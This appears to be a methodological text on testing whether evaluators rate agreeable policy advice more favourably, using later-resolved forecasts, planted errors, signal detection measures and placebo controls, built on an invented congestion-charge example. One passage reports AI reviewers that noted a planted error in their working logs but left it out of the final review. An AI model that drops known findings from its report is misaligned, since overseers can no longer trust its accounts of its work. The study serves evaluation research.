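A brief that weighs cleaner air against lost trade usually makes predictions too, such as how far traffic will fall or how much money the charge will raise. Testers can collect ratings of such briefs now, wait for the traffic counts and the accounts, and then check whether evaluators rated advice that matched their prior views higher than opposing advice that proved equally accurate. Unlike known-answer items, these *later-resolved items* can concern the policy the evaluators are arguing about, and nobody can look up the answers at the time of rating.

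### Scoring the advice

The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so a forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. Some tournaments add up the squared errors for both possible outcomes, which doubles every score.

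If an event has a true probability q and a forecaster says p, her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The term (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q, so she gets the best expected score by stating what she believes. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *proper*. The term q(1 − q) comes from luck, and no forecaster can reduce it.

Suppose the city gets one brief for the congestion charge and one against it, and both forecast the charge's first year. The city then adopts the charge. All the numbers are invented.

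| If the city adopts the charge | Brief for the charge | Brief against the charge | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic in the centre falls by at least 10% | 80% | 30% | It did |
| Revenue covers the running costs | 70% | 20% | It did not |
| Average Brier score | 0.265 | 0.265 | |

Before the charge began, a panel rated both briefs from 1 to 7, half the panel with a correction and half without. The briefs turned out equally accurate, since each contained one good forecast and one bad one.

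| Average rating | No correction | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters, brief for the charge | 5.6 | 5.0 |
| Supporters, brief against | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| Opponents, brief for the charge | 3.4 | 4.5 |
| Opponents, brief against | 5.2 | 4.7 |
| Average advantage of the congenial brief | 1.7 | 0.3 |

The correction reduced the prior-agreement effect from 1.7 points to 0.3. Testers could have calculated this without waiting for the outcomes, because supporters and opponents rated the same two briefs. They need the outcomes to find out whether the correction harmed the panel's judgement. Suppose the panel rates 200 briefs with and without the correction. Once the outcomes are known, the more accurate half proves to have scored 0.8 points higher than the less accurate half without the correction, and 0.7 points higher with it. The correction has only slightly reduced the panel's ability to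 tell more accurate briefs from less accurate ones. If the gap had fallen to 0.1, the correction would have removed most of what made the ratings useful.

Testers can also use outcomes to judge how far to trust evaluators' own views. An earlier example assumed that an evaluator's views on transport were right 70% of the time, which justified much of the gap in her confidence. Testers can measure how often she is right by recording her forecasts before she reads any briefs and comparing them with the outcomes.

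### Finding questions that will settle

Forecasting tournaments are a ready source of questions and a good model for writing new ones. In November 2025, Good Judgment Open (2025), a public forecasting site, asked whether the International Monetary Fund would lower its projection of global growth in 2026 below 3.1% in its April outlook. The question specified a closing date and the table that would settle it, and excluded the Fund's interim updates. A question about the congestion charge needs to be just as precise, specifying, for example, which sensors count as the centre, which months to compare, and which published report will be used to decide the answer.

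Most tournament questions are about what will happen, but policy advice depends on what difference a policy would make. A *conditional forecast* gives the probability of an outcome if some condition holds, and testers discard it if the condition does not. A brief might give a 60% chance that traffic falls by 10% with the charge and a 20% chance without it. If the city adopts the charge, testers can score only the 60% forecast. They can never score the 40-point difference, which is the reason for the advice. They also can't score opponents' claims about what would have happened without the charge, so they should use briefs about several cities, some of which adopt a charge and some of which reject one.

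A pair of conditional forecasts can mislead even when both are accurate. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, give the example of a mask mandate during the COVID-19 pandemic. A forecaster may think a government is most likely to impose a mandate when many people are dying. She will then predict more deaths with a mandate than without one, even if she is sure masks save lives.

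The same can happen with traffic. Suppose that next year's traffic is equally likely to be 110 or 100 on some index, and that a charge would lower either figure by 5. The council adopts the charge in 80% of the high-traffic cases and 20% of the low-traffic ones. Average traffic is then 103 with the charge and 102 without it, so a forecaster who predicts both averages correctly seems to say that the charge increases traffic.

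Karger and colleagues avoid this by asking forecasters to assume that the government introduces the policy immediately and that nothing else changes. The answers then describe the policy's effect, but no outcome can show whether they are correct.

Decision markets, in which people bet on the result of each possible action and the bets guide the decision, have a related problem. According to *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021), forecasters may have no reason to report honestly if the action with the best forecast is always taken, but they can have one if the choice is left partly to chance. A city is unlikely to decide on a charge by lot, but it could use a lottery to choose which districts try it first. The remaining districts would then show roughly what happens without a charge. Randomised trials also assign a policy by chance, which is why they can settle a claim about its effect.

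Without a trial, testers can use a statistical model to estimate what would have happened otherwise. *No Note Is an Island* (2026) does this for 40 questions about policy changes on the Chinese platform Weibo. The researchers put the questions to language models and to 12 people. They fitted a model to activity before each change, projected it forward as if the change had not been made, and compared the projection with what happened. They labelled a difference within 20% as stable and anything larger as an increase or decrease.

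The answers are only as reliable as the projection, and the researchers chose the 20% threshold after seeing how many questions would fall into each class. Testers checking for agreement bias should fix the threshold beforehand, because moving it can change which side's briefs count as accurate.

### Predicting the results of policy trials

Researchers who run trials sometimes ask other people to predict the results before publishing them. The Social Science Prediction Platform hosts such surveys, including ones on tax exemptions for food in Papua New Guinea and a programme for rice farmers in India. David McKenzie and Edward Miguel report in *How can you use the Social Science Prediction Platform for development papers?* that the platform had reached 100 projects by early 2025, with a median of 79 forecasts per completed project. A tester could take such a trial, write one brief predicting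 that the programme will work and one predicting that it won't, and collect ratings before the results appear.

These surveys show which kinds of mistake to expect in the advice. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2018) asked academic experts to forecast how hard people would work at a simple task under 15 incentives. According to their VoxEU summary, they contacted 314 experts, showed them three benchmark results to help them calibrate, and received complete forecasts from 208. The average forecast was more accurate than 96% of individual forecasts. Academic rank, citations and field did not predict accuracy, and the experts were no better than non-experts at ranking the incentives.

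The later study by DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025), in *Forecasting Social Science*, covers 100 projects and 53,298 forecasts, with results for 66 of them the projects. Forecasters overestimated effects on average, though their average forecast still predicted the real effect well. More confident forecasters were less accurate. *Simple models predict behavior at least as well as behavioral scientists* (2022) found that behavioural scientists were similarly optimistic about interventions from their own field. The policy trials that McKenzie and Miguel describe fit this pattern. Three programmes to reduce irregular migration from The Gambia had smaller effects than experts predicted, and housing subsidies for refugees in Jordan had no effect or a negative one on some of the main outcomes.

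This optimism can distort a test of agreement bias. If every brief for the charge predicts a large fall in traffic, those briefs will tend to turn out less accurate than the ones against it, and opponents who reject briefs for the charge out of habit will look discerning. As with known-answer items, the testers need to balance the two sides, for example by including briefs against the charge that predict a large fall in shop sales.

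Few of these surveys were designed to study forecasters' earlier views. Vivalt and Coville (2023) come closest in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* They surveyed 400 policymakers, aid practitioners and researchers, most of them recruited at World Bank or Inter-American Development Bank workshops or offices. For programmes such as cash payments to families on condition that their children attend school, participants assigned probabilities to possible effects on enrolment, from a 5-point fall to a 10-point rise. Policymakers expected larger effects than researchers did and were more certain of them, although they said they knew less about the programmes.

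Participants then saw hypothetical results that included a study 2 points above or 2 points below their own average expectation. They changed their expectations more when the news was good. They also paid too little attention to how precise a result was, and together these biases could lead them to expect an effect almost 10% larger than Bayes' rule would give from the same starting point. The three groups did not differ significantly in these biases. Because good and bad news were equally far from what participants expected, the study measures bias towards results people hope for, not towards results that agree with their earlier view, much as Thaler's experiment did. It also has no later outcome to compare with the answers.

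Its method of recording beliefs is still useful. Before the congestion panel reads any briefs, each evaluator could assign probabilities to a range of possible falls in traffic. A brief that predicts a 12% fall is then 2 percentage points from the forecast of an evaluator who expected 10%, and 9 from that of one who expected 3%, and all three forecasts can be checked against the same traffic counts. Testers should also ask for each evaluator's stance on the charge, since someone may expect a large fall in traffic and still oppose the charge because of its effect on shopkeepers.

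### Language models as forecasters

Language models now predict trial results well enough to be a realistic source of policy advice. Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, applied an automated method to 276 experiments from the economics literature and reported 78% accuracy. This figure is hard to interpret because a model may have read about published experiments during training. The predictions were also weaker on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, subjects on which evaluators are likely to have strong views.

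In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) avoided most of this problem by using trials whose results first appeared in 2026, after the models' cutoff dates. The models were given the registered plan for each trial, without internet access, and predicted the size of each effect. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, made 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a benchmark that always predicted the average effect in the other papers.

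To screen for leaks, Vivalt checked when each paper first appeared, searched for earlier mentions of the results in talks, CVs and news reports, and asked the models whether they recalled any results. They recalled nothing about the papers she kept, but they did recall some results from papers she had already excluded. Every model beat the benchmark even when she removed up to half of the papers, starting with the best-predicted ones, so a few leaked results are unlikely to explain the finding.

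The forecasts in a brief written by such a model will often be close to the truth, so testers may have to get the less accurate briefs from another source. A developer who uses models as evaluators can also run the test on them, as long as the testers apply the same screening.

### Delay, missing outcomes and early news

The most obvious drawback is the wait for answers. The question about the growth projection took almost five months to settle, and one about the first year of a congestion charge would take at least twelve. By then, the developer may have replaced the adviser. Testers can shorten the wait by choosing trials that have finished but not yet reported, or by asking about the first month of traffic. But the first month shows little about whether drivers return once they are used to paying.

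Many questions are never answered. Vivalt's models drafted 14,103 questions from the trial plans, but only 5,307 could be matched to a reported result, and 1,459, about one in ten of those drafted, passed all the later steps. Losses on this scale matter most when one side loses more of its predictions than the other. If the city cancels its survey of shops but keeps its traffic sensors, most of the opponents' predictions will drop out of the test.

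Agreement bias can also affect the scoring of unclear questions, because someone has to decide whether the result counts as a hit. A supporter of the charge may accept a 9.6% fall as "about 10%". Vivalt had reviewers match results to questions without seeing the forecasts, and testers should do the same, with reviewers who know neither the briefs nor the panel's ratings.

As with known-answer items, the questions that get settled tend to differ from the ones the city cares about most. Vivalt points out that well-documented studies may be the easiest to forecast. In the congestion example, questions about traffic counts can be settled clearly, but the effect on the character of the centre may never be.

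News can also reach evaluators early. People with strong views on the charge are the most likely to follow reports about it, and an evaluator who has read a leaked pilot study will rate the accurate brief higher because of it. Testers should collect all ratings before the earliest expected disclosure and ask evaluators what they have heard. Collecting ratings with and without the correction in the same weeks also helps, because any leak then affects both equally.

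### Luck

Suppose each event in a series of questions has a 70% chance of happening, and one adviser always forecasts 70% while another always forecasts 50%. The first adviser has an expected Brier score of 0.21, against 0.25 for the second, but scores worse on every question where the event doesn't happen. Over ten independent questions, the second adviser gets the better score about 15% of the time and ties another 20%. The expected difference reaches twice its standard error only after about 84 questions.

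Answers to questions about the same charge are not independent, because a fuel price rise affects all of them. The 40 questions in *No Note Is an Island* came from only five policy changes, so they contain far less information than 40 separate events would.

Luck doesn't bias the comparison between supporters and opponents of the charge, because both groups rate the same brief before anyone knows the outcome. It mainly weakens the check on discrimination. It becomes a more serious problem when a developer has only old ratings, with a single evaluator for each brief, because testers then have to use accuracy as their measure of quality. Suppose half of the variation in accuracy is luck, and congenial briefs were good enough to deserve 0.6 points more. Adjusting for accuracy removes only half of that difference, and the remaining 0.3 points look like agreement bias even though they reflect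 better advice.

Testers can reduce the role of luck by asking for quantities instead of yes-or-no answers. If traffic falls by 11%, a forecast of a 12% fall is better than a forecast of 2%. Testers should also allow for error in the outcome itself. A trial result is an estimate, so Vivalt subtracted its squared standard error from the squared forecast error. On the questions where this was possible, the adjustment cut GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error from 0.024 to 0.015.

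### Substitutes for waiting

Karger and colleagues propose reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasters without using outcomes. The organisers divide forecasters with good track records into two separate groups and reward each person for coming close to the other group's median forecast. If everyone expects the others to work carefully towards the truth, each person's best strategy is to do the same. In *Improving judgments of existential risk*, Tetlock and co-authors (2022) recommend the method for risks on which feedback comes slowly.

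Karger and colleagues tested it on questions that were later answered. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three conditions and asked them to predict ten things, such as COVID-19 cases and oil prices, a few weeks ahead. One group expected a prize for the best Brier scores, another expected a prize for coming closest to the forecasts of an expert panel, and a control group had no incentive to be accurate. The two scored groups were about equally accurate on the main measure, and both beat the control group. On a second measure, which used each person's full range of estimates, the Brier-score group did slightly better than the expert-panel group (p = 0.03).

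They then asked two teams of a dozen strong forecasters how 13 policies would affect American COVID-19 deaths. The teams ranked the policies similarly (a correlation of 0.83) without communicating. Some of the ranking fits later research, such as the small effect of banning gatherings of more than 50 people. But the forecasters predicted about 280,000 deaths in 2020, and the actual number was just under 379,000. So careful panels can agree and still be wrong. In an anonymous survey, 7 of 19 participants said they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief.

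Paying forecasters to match the rest of their panel is a particular problem for a test of agreement bias, because the panel's shared prior can become the answer key. Suppose a panel of transport planners expects a road charge to cut traffic by 12%, but the true figure would be 6%. A planner who privately expects 6% earns more by answering 12%. Testers who use the panel's median will then mark a brief that says 12% as accurate, and evaluators who prefer that brief because they already believed it will appear to have good judgement.

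Mixing supporters and opponents in the panel doesn't solve this. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that prediction markets that pay out without an outcome are truthful only if the participants start from a common prior, which a panel chosen for its disagreement lacks. If the supporters' median is 12% and the opponents' is 3%, the panel's answer depends on how many of each the testers recruited.

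A strong language model's forecast could replace the panel's median and would be available immediately. But it would have the same weakness wherever the model shares the evaluators' prior. Zahraei and colleagues found that models that judge arguments can favour their own trained beliefs.

Testers can make limited use of either substitute if they include some questions that will be answered soon. They can use those answers to check whether the panel or model errs more in favour of the charge than against it, and by how much. If it overstates falls in traffic by an average of 4 points, they should not use it to judge between two briefs whose forecasts differ by 6 points. They can treat the remaining scores as provisional and replace them as the traffic counts and accounts come in.

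## Testing with errors planted in agreeable and disagreeable advice

Testers who cannot wait a year for traffic counts can use *planted errors*, which are mistakes they deliberately add to the advice to see whether evaluators find them. The method works on whole policy briefs, because testers only have to know that a particular sentence is wrong, not whether a congestion charge is a good idea. Rahman and colleagues found that people accept wrong advice more often when it agrees with them, but acceptance rates don't show whether people missed the flaw or saw it and let it pass. Planted errors can help testers tell these failures apart, which matters because they need different corrections.

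### Setting up the test

In the invented congestion example, the testers write pairs of briefs from the same sources, one for the charge and one against it, and put matching errors in both briefs.

| Error | Brief for the charge | Brief against the charge |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong denominator | Says 60% of drivers would switch to the bus, when 240 of 2,000 said so | Says 60% of drivers would shop elsewhere, when 240 of 2,000 said so |
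| Misread study | Presents a one-month fall in traffic abroad as permanent | Presents a one-month fall in shop sales abroad as permanent |
| Missing cost | Leaves out the cost of running the cameras | Recommends bus lanes instead and leaves out the cost of building them |

The test then has five steps:

1. Write each brief in four versions, for and against the charge, with and without the error. Attach whatever an evaluator needs to find the error, such as the survey counts and a summary of the study.
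2. Try the briefs out on people with no strong view on the charge. Keep the errors that about half of them find, and that they find equally often in both briefs.
3. Record each panel member's stance, then give her one version of each pair at random. Apply the correction to a random half of the panel.
4. Ask her to mark every passage she thinks is wrong, explain why, and say how sure she is.
5. Count a *hit* when she marks the planted error, and a *false alarm* when she marks the same passage in the error-free version, where it is correct.

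Nobody should see two versions of the same pair, since comparing them would reveal the error. As in the known-answer test, supporters and opponents read the same texts, so agreeable advice is no harder to check than disagreeable advice.

Without the error-free briefs, testers cannot tell an evaluator who is good at finding mistakes from one who complains about everything she dislikes.

### What referees found in papers they liked and disliked

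The best-known evidence that agreement affects whether people find errors comes from an accident in Mahoney's *Publication Prejudices* (1977). Mahoney sent a made-up manuscript to 75 referees of the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, which promoted behaviourist psychology, and received 67 reviews. The manuscript tested whether children lose interest in an activity once someone stops rewarding them for it, a claim that behaviourists strongly denied. All the referees read the same introduction and method, but some then read results that supported the behaviourist view, and others read the same results with the labels on two curves swapped. The rest got either no results or ambiguous ones with a discussion that leaned for or against the behaviourist view.

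The method section contained a mistake that Mahoney had overlooked. It described eight children divided into groups of three, which is impossible, while the results gave data for twelve.

| Manuscript | Referees who pointed out the mistake |
|---|---|
| Congenial results | 3 of 12 (25%) |
| Uncongenial results | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| No results | 5 of 14 (36%) |
| Ambiguous results, congenial discussion | 7 of 13 (54%) |
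| Ambiguous results, uncongenial discussion | 4 of 14 (29%) |

The gap between the first two groups is large, but they included only 26 people. Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples, gives p = 0.047. If one more referee of the congenial manuscript had noticed the mistake, p would have been about 0.11. The difference was reversed in the groups with ambiguous results. With those groups included, 10 of 25 referees pointed out the mistake in a congenial manuscript and 14 of 28 in an uncongenial one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

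Mahoney also hadn't planned the comparison, and he inferred the referees' views from the journal they worked for. Every manuscript contained the mistake, so he couldn't measure false alarms. His firmer result is that referees rated the same method an average of 4.2 out of 6 when the results agreed with their presumed views and 2.4 when they didn't.

A later, much larger test used deliberate errors. Science News' *Journal bias* describes how Leopold, an orthopaedic surgeon, and his team put five subtle mistakes into a made-up paper and sent it to over 200 referees. Half the referees got a version in which the treatment worked, and half got one that found no difference. The first group found an average of 0.41 of the five mistakes (8%), and the second found 0.85 (17%). This is better evidence than Mahoney's that a paper's result affects how many mistakes a referee reports. But it shows a preference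 for positive results, which is not quite the same as a preference for results the referee already believed.

Such preferences may also be weaker than the early studies suggest. According to Discover's *do peer reviewers prefer significant results*, a later preregistered field experiment confirmed that referees favour statistically significant results, but the effect was modest, while the few earlier studies of this kind generally found larger ones.

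Referees miss most planted errors, whatever the paper's result. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 referees of the medical journal *BMJ* three papers with nine major errors in each. The referees found an average of 2.58 errors in the first paper and 3.0 in the third, and training hardly helped. Over 60% of those who rejected a paper pointed out its biased randomisation, the error referees found most often, compared with under 40% of those who did not reject it. Finding an error may lead a referee to reject, or a referee who wants to reject may list more errors. Testers of a correction should therefore ask for the list of errors before the rating.

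### Errors that produce a welcome result

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested how people check their own work. Candidates for research jobs at the World Bank analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme, and the data used 99 to mark a missing test score. The data dictionary explained this, but a candidate who overlooked the explanation would get a wrong answer.

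Candidates first read about six real trials with positive effects, and over 87% then predicted an effect of similar size. Each candidate analysed two datasets. For half the candidates, leaving in the 99s made the programme look helpful in the first dataset and harmful in the second, and for the other half the order was reversed. The correct answer was always close to zero.

Among the 788 candidates in the main analysis, 7.8% of those who would have got the expected result first spotted the error at that stage. An unexpected result raised detection by 1.41 percentage points, or 18%, though the evidence for this increase is borderline (two-sided p = 0.051). Ferman and Finamor's preregistered analysis used only the first dataset and gave an increase of 1.03 points (p = 0.61). They added the second dataset after realising that it measured the same thing more precisely. Better-trained candidates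 found the error more often but showed no sign of being less biased, much as training did not protect Koehler's scientists.

The experiment suggests that people can check advice less when they agree with it, even when nobody is judging an opponent's work. It also shows that hard items are poor tests, because when over 90% of people miss an error, hundreds of participants are barely enough to detect a bias.

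### Separating seeing an error from objecting to it

Evaluators may catch more planted errors in briefs they disagree with just by objecting more readily, without being better at detecting errors. Signal detection theory, already applied to acceptance rates, separates the ability to detect errors from the readiness to object.

Here, each passage gives the reader an impression of how wrong it is, and she objects when that impression passes her threshold. *Sensitivity*, d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the average impressions of wrong and correct passages, in standard deviations. The *criterion*, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the two averages. At c = 0, she misses wrong passages at the same rate as she objects to correct ones. A positive c means she is reluctant to object.

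If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

where z(p) is the point on the standard normal curve with a share p of the curve below it. For example, z(50%) is 0 and z(84%) is about 1.

Suppose the congestion panel produces these invented rates:

| | Congenial briefs | Uncongenial briefs |
|---|---|---|
| Hits | 45% | 65% |
| False alarms | 10% | 20% |
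| z(H) | −0.126 | 0.385 |
| z(F) | −1.282 | −0.842 |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.16 | 1.23 |
| Criterion c | 0.70 | 0.23 |

Evaluators see errors about equally well in briefs they agree with and briefs they disagree with, since d′ is nearly the same for both. They miss many errors in the briefs they agree with mainly because they are less ready to object to them, which the hit rates alone don't show. If they used the same threshold for these briefs as for the ones they disagree with, they would find about 64% of the errors in them and raise false alarms 21% of the time.

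On this scale, the prior-agreement effect is the difference between the two criteria, 0.48 standard deviations. The same difference measured after a correction is the residual effect Δ, which is negative if evaluators now object more readily to advice they agree with than to advice they disagree with.

As with acceptance rates, a difference in c can be reasonable. An evaluator who expects more mistakes in briefs she disagrees with should object to them on weaker grounds. Her expectation is wrong in this test because the testers planted errors equally often in both kinds of brief, but she cannot know that.

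The formulas assume that impressions of right and wrong passages follow normal curves with the same spread. Testers can check this with the confidence ratings from step 4. Counting only confident objections gives one pair of hit and false-alarm rates, and including doubtful ones gives another. If the pairs for congenial and uncongenial briefs all lie on one curve, the two kinds of brief differ only in the threshold for objecting.

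If nobody raises a false alarm, z(F) is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count of objections and 1 to each count of readings before calculating the rates. Pooling evaluators who have different thresholds can also lower d′. Two evaluators who both have a d′ of 1.2, one with c = 0.5 and the other with c = −0.5, have a pooled d′ of only 1.06. A correction that only brings their thresholds together will therefore seem to make them better at detecting errors.

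### Choosing a correction to fit the pattern

The next table keeps the uncongenial rates at 65% and 20% and varies the rates for congenial briefs. The numbers are again invented.

| Pattern on congenial briefs | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow to object | 45% | 10% | 1.16 | 0.70 |
| Worse at seeing errors | 53% | 30% | 0.60 | 0.22 |
| Both | 30% | 20% | 0.32 | 0.68 |

Evaluators who are slow to object already have the information the developer needs, so a correction only has to elicit it. Testers can ask evaluators to name the weakest passage in every brief, whatever they think of it overall. Testers can also adjust the ratings statistically, for example by counting tentative objections as well as confident ones for briefs the evaluator agrees with.

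If d′ is lower for congenial briefs, the correction has to change how people read, because no adjustment can recover an error that nobody saw. It could hide the conclusion, have evaluators consider the opposite possibility, or pair them with an opponent who points out the faults. Asking evaluators for the weakest passage would help less here, because they would often name a sound one.

A developer might instead send every brief to someone who disagrees with it. That helps in the second pattern, where opponents of a brief find more errors and raise fewer false alarms. In the first pattern, it raises the hit rate from 45% to 65% but doubles the false alarms, so checkers will wrongly flag more sound advice that they dislike.

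Testers should then measure d′ and c again for both kinds of brief. A plain instruction to be more critical could lower both criteria by the same amount, in which case the panel would find more errors but the gap of 0.48 between them would be unchanged.

### What tests of AI reviewers add

Developers who use language models as evaluators can run the same test on them, but recent tests of AI reviewers show why they should not count only the errors caught. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best system, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, caught 71, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30. But GPT-5.5 made 512 comments and Reviewer3 only 125. Litvak did not check whether the other comments were justified, so GPT-5.5 may have caught more errors partly because it comments more readily. GPT-5.5 without the extra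 reasoning made 704 comments and caught 66 errors, which suggests that commenting more does not always help.

Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, measured false alarms. They planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent preprints and had twelve AI reviewers assess the altered copies and an unaltered copy of each paper. Because a preprint can contain mistakes of its own, they used computer algebra, executed code or a panel of models to check each clear objection to an unaltered copy before calling it false. Most of the reviewers had false-positive rates below 10%. Testers should check objections to their error-free briefs in the same way, since evaluators may find a fault that the testers overlooked.

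Reviewers can also find an error and not report it. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers with one planted error each, and counted a success only if the review listed the error among the paper's weaknesses. The best system succeeded on 27% of the papers. In some of its failures, it had identified the error in its working log but left it out of the final review.

Human evaluators keep no such log, but testers can get the same information with a forced choice. After the panel has finished rating, they show each evaluator the correct and the wrong version of a passage side by side and ask which one is wrong. She has to pick one, so her readiness to object no longer affects the result. An evaluator with a d′ of 1.2 should pick correctly about 80% of the time. If she does equally well on passages from briefs she agrees with and briefs she disagrees with, but objected to fewer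 of the errors in the agreeable briefs when rating, she was applying a higher threshold for objecting to those briefs.

Neither Litvak nor Zubeldia and colleagues varied whether a paper's conclusion agreed with the reviewer's view. Their results show how well models find errors, so a developer would have to measure the effect of prior agreement separately.

### Errors that are too easy or too hard

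An error that everyone finds cannot reveal a bias. The errors in Litvak's first set were so basic that the models caught them at once, and he had to make new ones. A given difference in threshold also produces a smaller gap in hit rates when errors are easy. With a difference of 0.48, the hit rates are about 19 points apart when evaluators find half of the errors overall, but only about 2 points apart when they find 99% of the errors in uncongenial briefs and about 97% of those in congenial ones.

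Zubeldia and colleagues planted errors at three levels of severity. Among the numerical errors, a subtle one changed the second decimal place, a clear one swapped two digits, and a blatant one made percentages add up to more than 100. Testers can prepare each error in the congestion briefs at several levels and use the pilot readers' hit rates to choose one.

They also have to make sure that the error can be found. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), the researchers reviewed their planted contradictions beforehand for this reason. A misread study is a particular problem because the brief may contain no clue to the error. Zubeldia and colleagues built an AI reviewer that retrieves and reads cited papers. It found 46.7% of the citation errors in astrophysics papers, and no other system found more than 26.7%. An evaluator who doesn't have the study can only suspect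 an error, and people are most suspicious of advice they dislike.

A clumsy edit can make a planted error too easy to find. *FLAWS* (2025), a collection of 713 pairs of papers and planted errors, describes the need to avoid traces that give an error away. Testers who change a sentence to make it wrong should also reword it in the error-free version, so that both versions have been through the same editing.

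### Errors that interact with the conclusion

The same error can help one brief and hurt the other. Overstating the fall in traffic strengthens a brief for the charge, but it weakens a brief against the charge and looks odd there, so any reader might query it. The errors in the first table avoid this problem because each one favours the brief that contains it. Such errors are probably also more realistic. *Prosocial motives underlie scientific censorship by scientists* cites an analysis of scientific papers in which 96% of the statistical errors supported the authors' hypotheses.

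An error that favours the brief's conclusion makes its claim more extreme, so a reader who expects a small effect has good reason to check the surprising figure. Ferman and Finamor's candidates similarly had some reason to check a negative result after reading about six positive ones. Part of any gap in error detection between agreeable and disagreeable briefs is then sound reasoning. Mahoney's planted error, an impossible group of eight children, avoids this problem because it favoured neither side.

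Testers can plant both self-serving and neutral errors, and report separately for each kind how detection rates differ between agreeable and disagreeable advice. If the gap appears only for self-serving errors, evaluators may be reacting to implausible numbers. A gap that also appears for neutral errors is harder to explain that way.

### Evaluators who suspect a test

If evaluators learn that some briefs contain planted errors, they will hunt for them and lower their threshold for calling something an error. The test will then measure what they can find when they try, which may be much more than they find when they produce ratings for training. When Mahoney sent his referees a questionnaire afterwards, 4 of the 57 who replied said they had been somewhat suspicious. A paid panel that rates dozens of briefs on one subject will probably notice more.

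Testers should therefore plant errors in a small share of the briefs and mix these with ordinary rating work. When recruiting the panel, they can say that some material is there for quality checks without saying which. Telling evaluators this is also fairer to them, since 13 of Mahoney's referees reacted badly, mainly to the deception. At the end, testers should ask evaluators what they suspected, and check whether the results change without those who suspected something.

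Putting only one error in each brief also avoids undercounting the errors a reviewer can detect, since a reviewer who finds several may stop listing them after the first few. *The Peer Review Process* reports that when Godlee, Gale and Martyn added eight errors to a paper in 1998, no referee found more than five. But one referee explained in Times Higher Education that he had listed three fatal flaws, called the paper unpublishable, and offered to look more closely if the editors wanted. His count therefore doesn't measure how many errors he could have found.

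### Errors of omission

The most serious faults in strategic advice are often things it leaves out, such as a cost, an affected group or an option that nobody considered. The bias is likely to be strong for these omissions too. In the opening example, an opponent of the charge noticed the missing delivery drivers only in the brief she disagreed with. If Singmann and co-authors are right that readers use their own knowledge to fill gaps in arguments they agree with, omissions are the errors readers are most likely to miss in agreeable advice.

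Deletions are the hardest errors to find. In Litvak's test, all seven errors that every system missed were deletions. He removed from one paper the statements that the researchers had registered their plans in advance and had reported all their measures, and no system flagged either omission. He cites an earlier benchmark in which models were bad at identifying deleted passages even when they were given both the original and the edited document.

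Omissions are hard to plant because every brief leaves something out. An evaluator who complains that a brief ignores motorcyclists may be right, even if the testers consider that brief complete. An omission also leaves no altered passage to mark. The usual false-alarm rate will be close to zero, because hardly anyone will claim that the camera costs are missing from a brief that states them.

One solution is to settle in advance what a brief must contain. A few supporters and opponents who are not on the panel agree on two lists. The first has points that any advice about the charge must cover, such as running costs, deliveries and exemptions for patients, and the second has points that it can leave out. The testers write a brief that covers the first list, delete one point and ask evaluators what is missing. Naming the deleted point counts as a hit, and asking for a point on the second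 list counts as a false alarm. Hits and false alarms now concern different points, so d′ is only a rough measure. Congenial and uncongenial briefs can still be compared fairly because both use the same lists.

Testers should report omissions separately from other errors, since a correction may work on one kind and fail on the other. If the correction hides whether the brief recommends the charge or bus lanes, an evaluator can still check a denominator, but she cannot tell whether the brief left out the cost of the cameras or of the building work.

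## Testing with placebo stances and deliberately added bias

Each test so far estimates Δ, but a test can miss a real agreement effect or show one that doesn't exist. The invented panel, for example, produced a false effect of 19 points because of its easy and hard questions. Testers can check for both faults by running the test in cases where they already know what Δ should be. With a *placebo stance*, which should have no bearing on the rating, Δ should be zero. With *added bias*, a bias of known size that testers introduce deliberately, Δ should rise by that amount without the correction and fall back when the correction is applied.

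### Where the logic comes from

Epidemiologists, who often have to study the causes of disease without experiments, check their results with *negative controls*. For example, older people who get a flu vaccine die less often in winter than those who don't. The vaccine may protect them, but healthier people may also be more likely to get vaccinated. So researchers compared the two groups in the months before the flu season, when the vaccine could not have saved anyone from flu. Vaccinated people were already dying less often, so part of the winter difference came from who chose to be vaccinated.

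A negative control can be an outcome that the supposed cause cannot affect, like deaths before the flu season, or a supposed cause that cannot affect the outcome. The congestion testers can check whether an evaluator's view of the charge predicts her ratings of briefs about museum opening hours, or whether her view of museum opening hours predicts her ratings of briefs about the charge.

The control is useful only if the suspected fault would affect it too. Deaths before the flu season work as a control because frail people are more likely to die in any month. If the testers suspect that opponents of the charge read more hastily than supporters, the museum briefs have to be as long and as full of figures as the congestion briefs, because hasty reading would do little harm with a three-line text.

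Laboratories also use *positive controls*. A lab testing water for lead will test a sample with a known amount of lead added, because a broken instrument and clean water can both give a reading of zero. Deliberately adding bias to ratings likewise checks that the test can detect bias.

### Placebos for the congestion panel

The simplest placebo is a stance on an unrelated subject. For example, the testers could ask each evaluator whether the museum should open on Mondays. They would then label the brief for the charge as congenial to those who want Monday opening and the brief against the charge as congenial to everyone else, and calculate Δ from these false labels.

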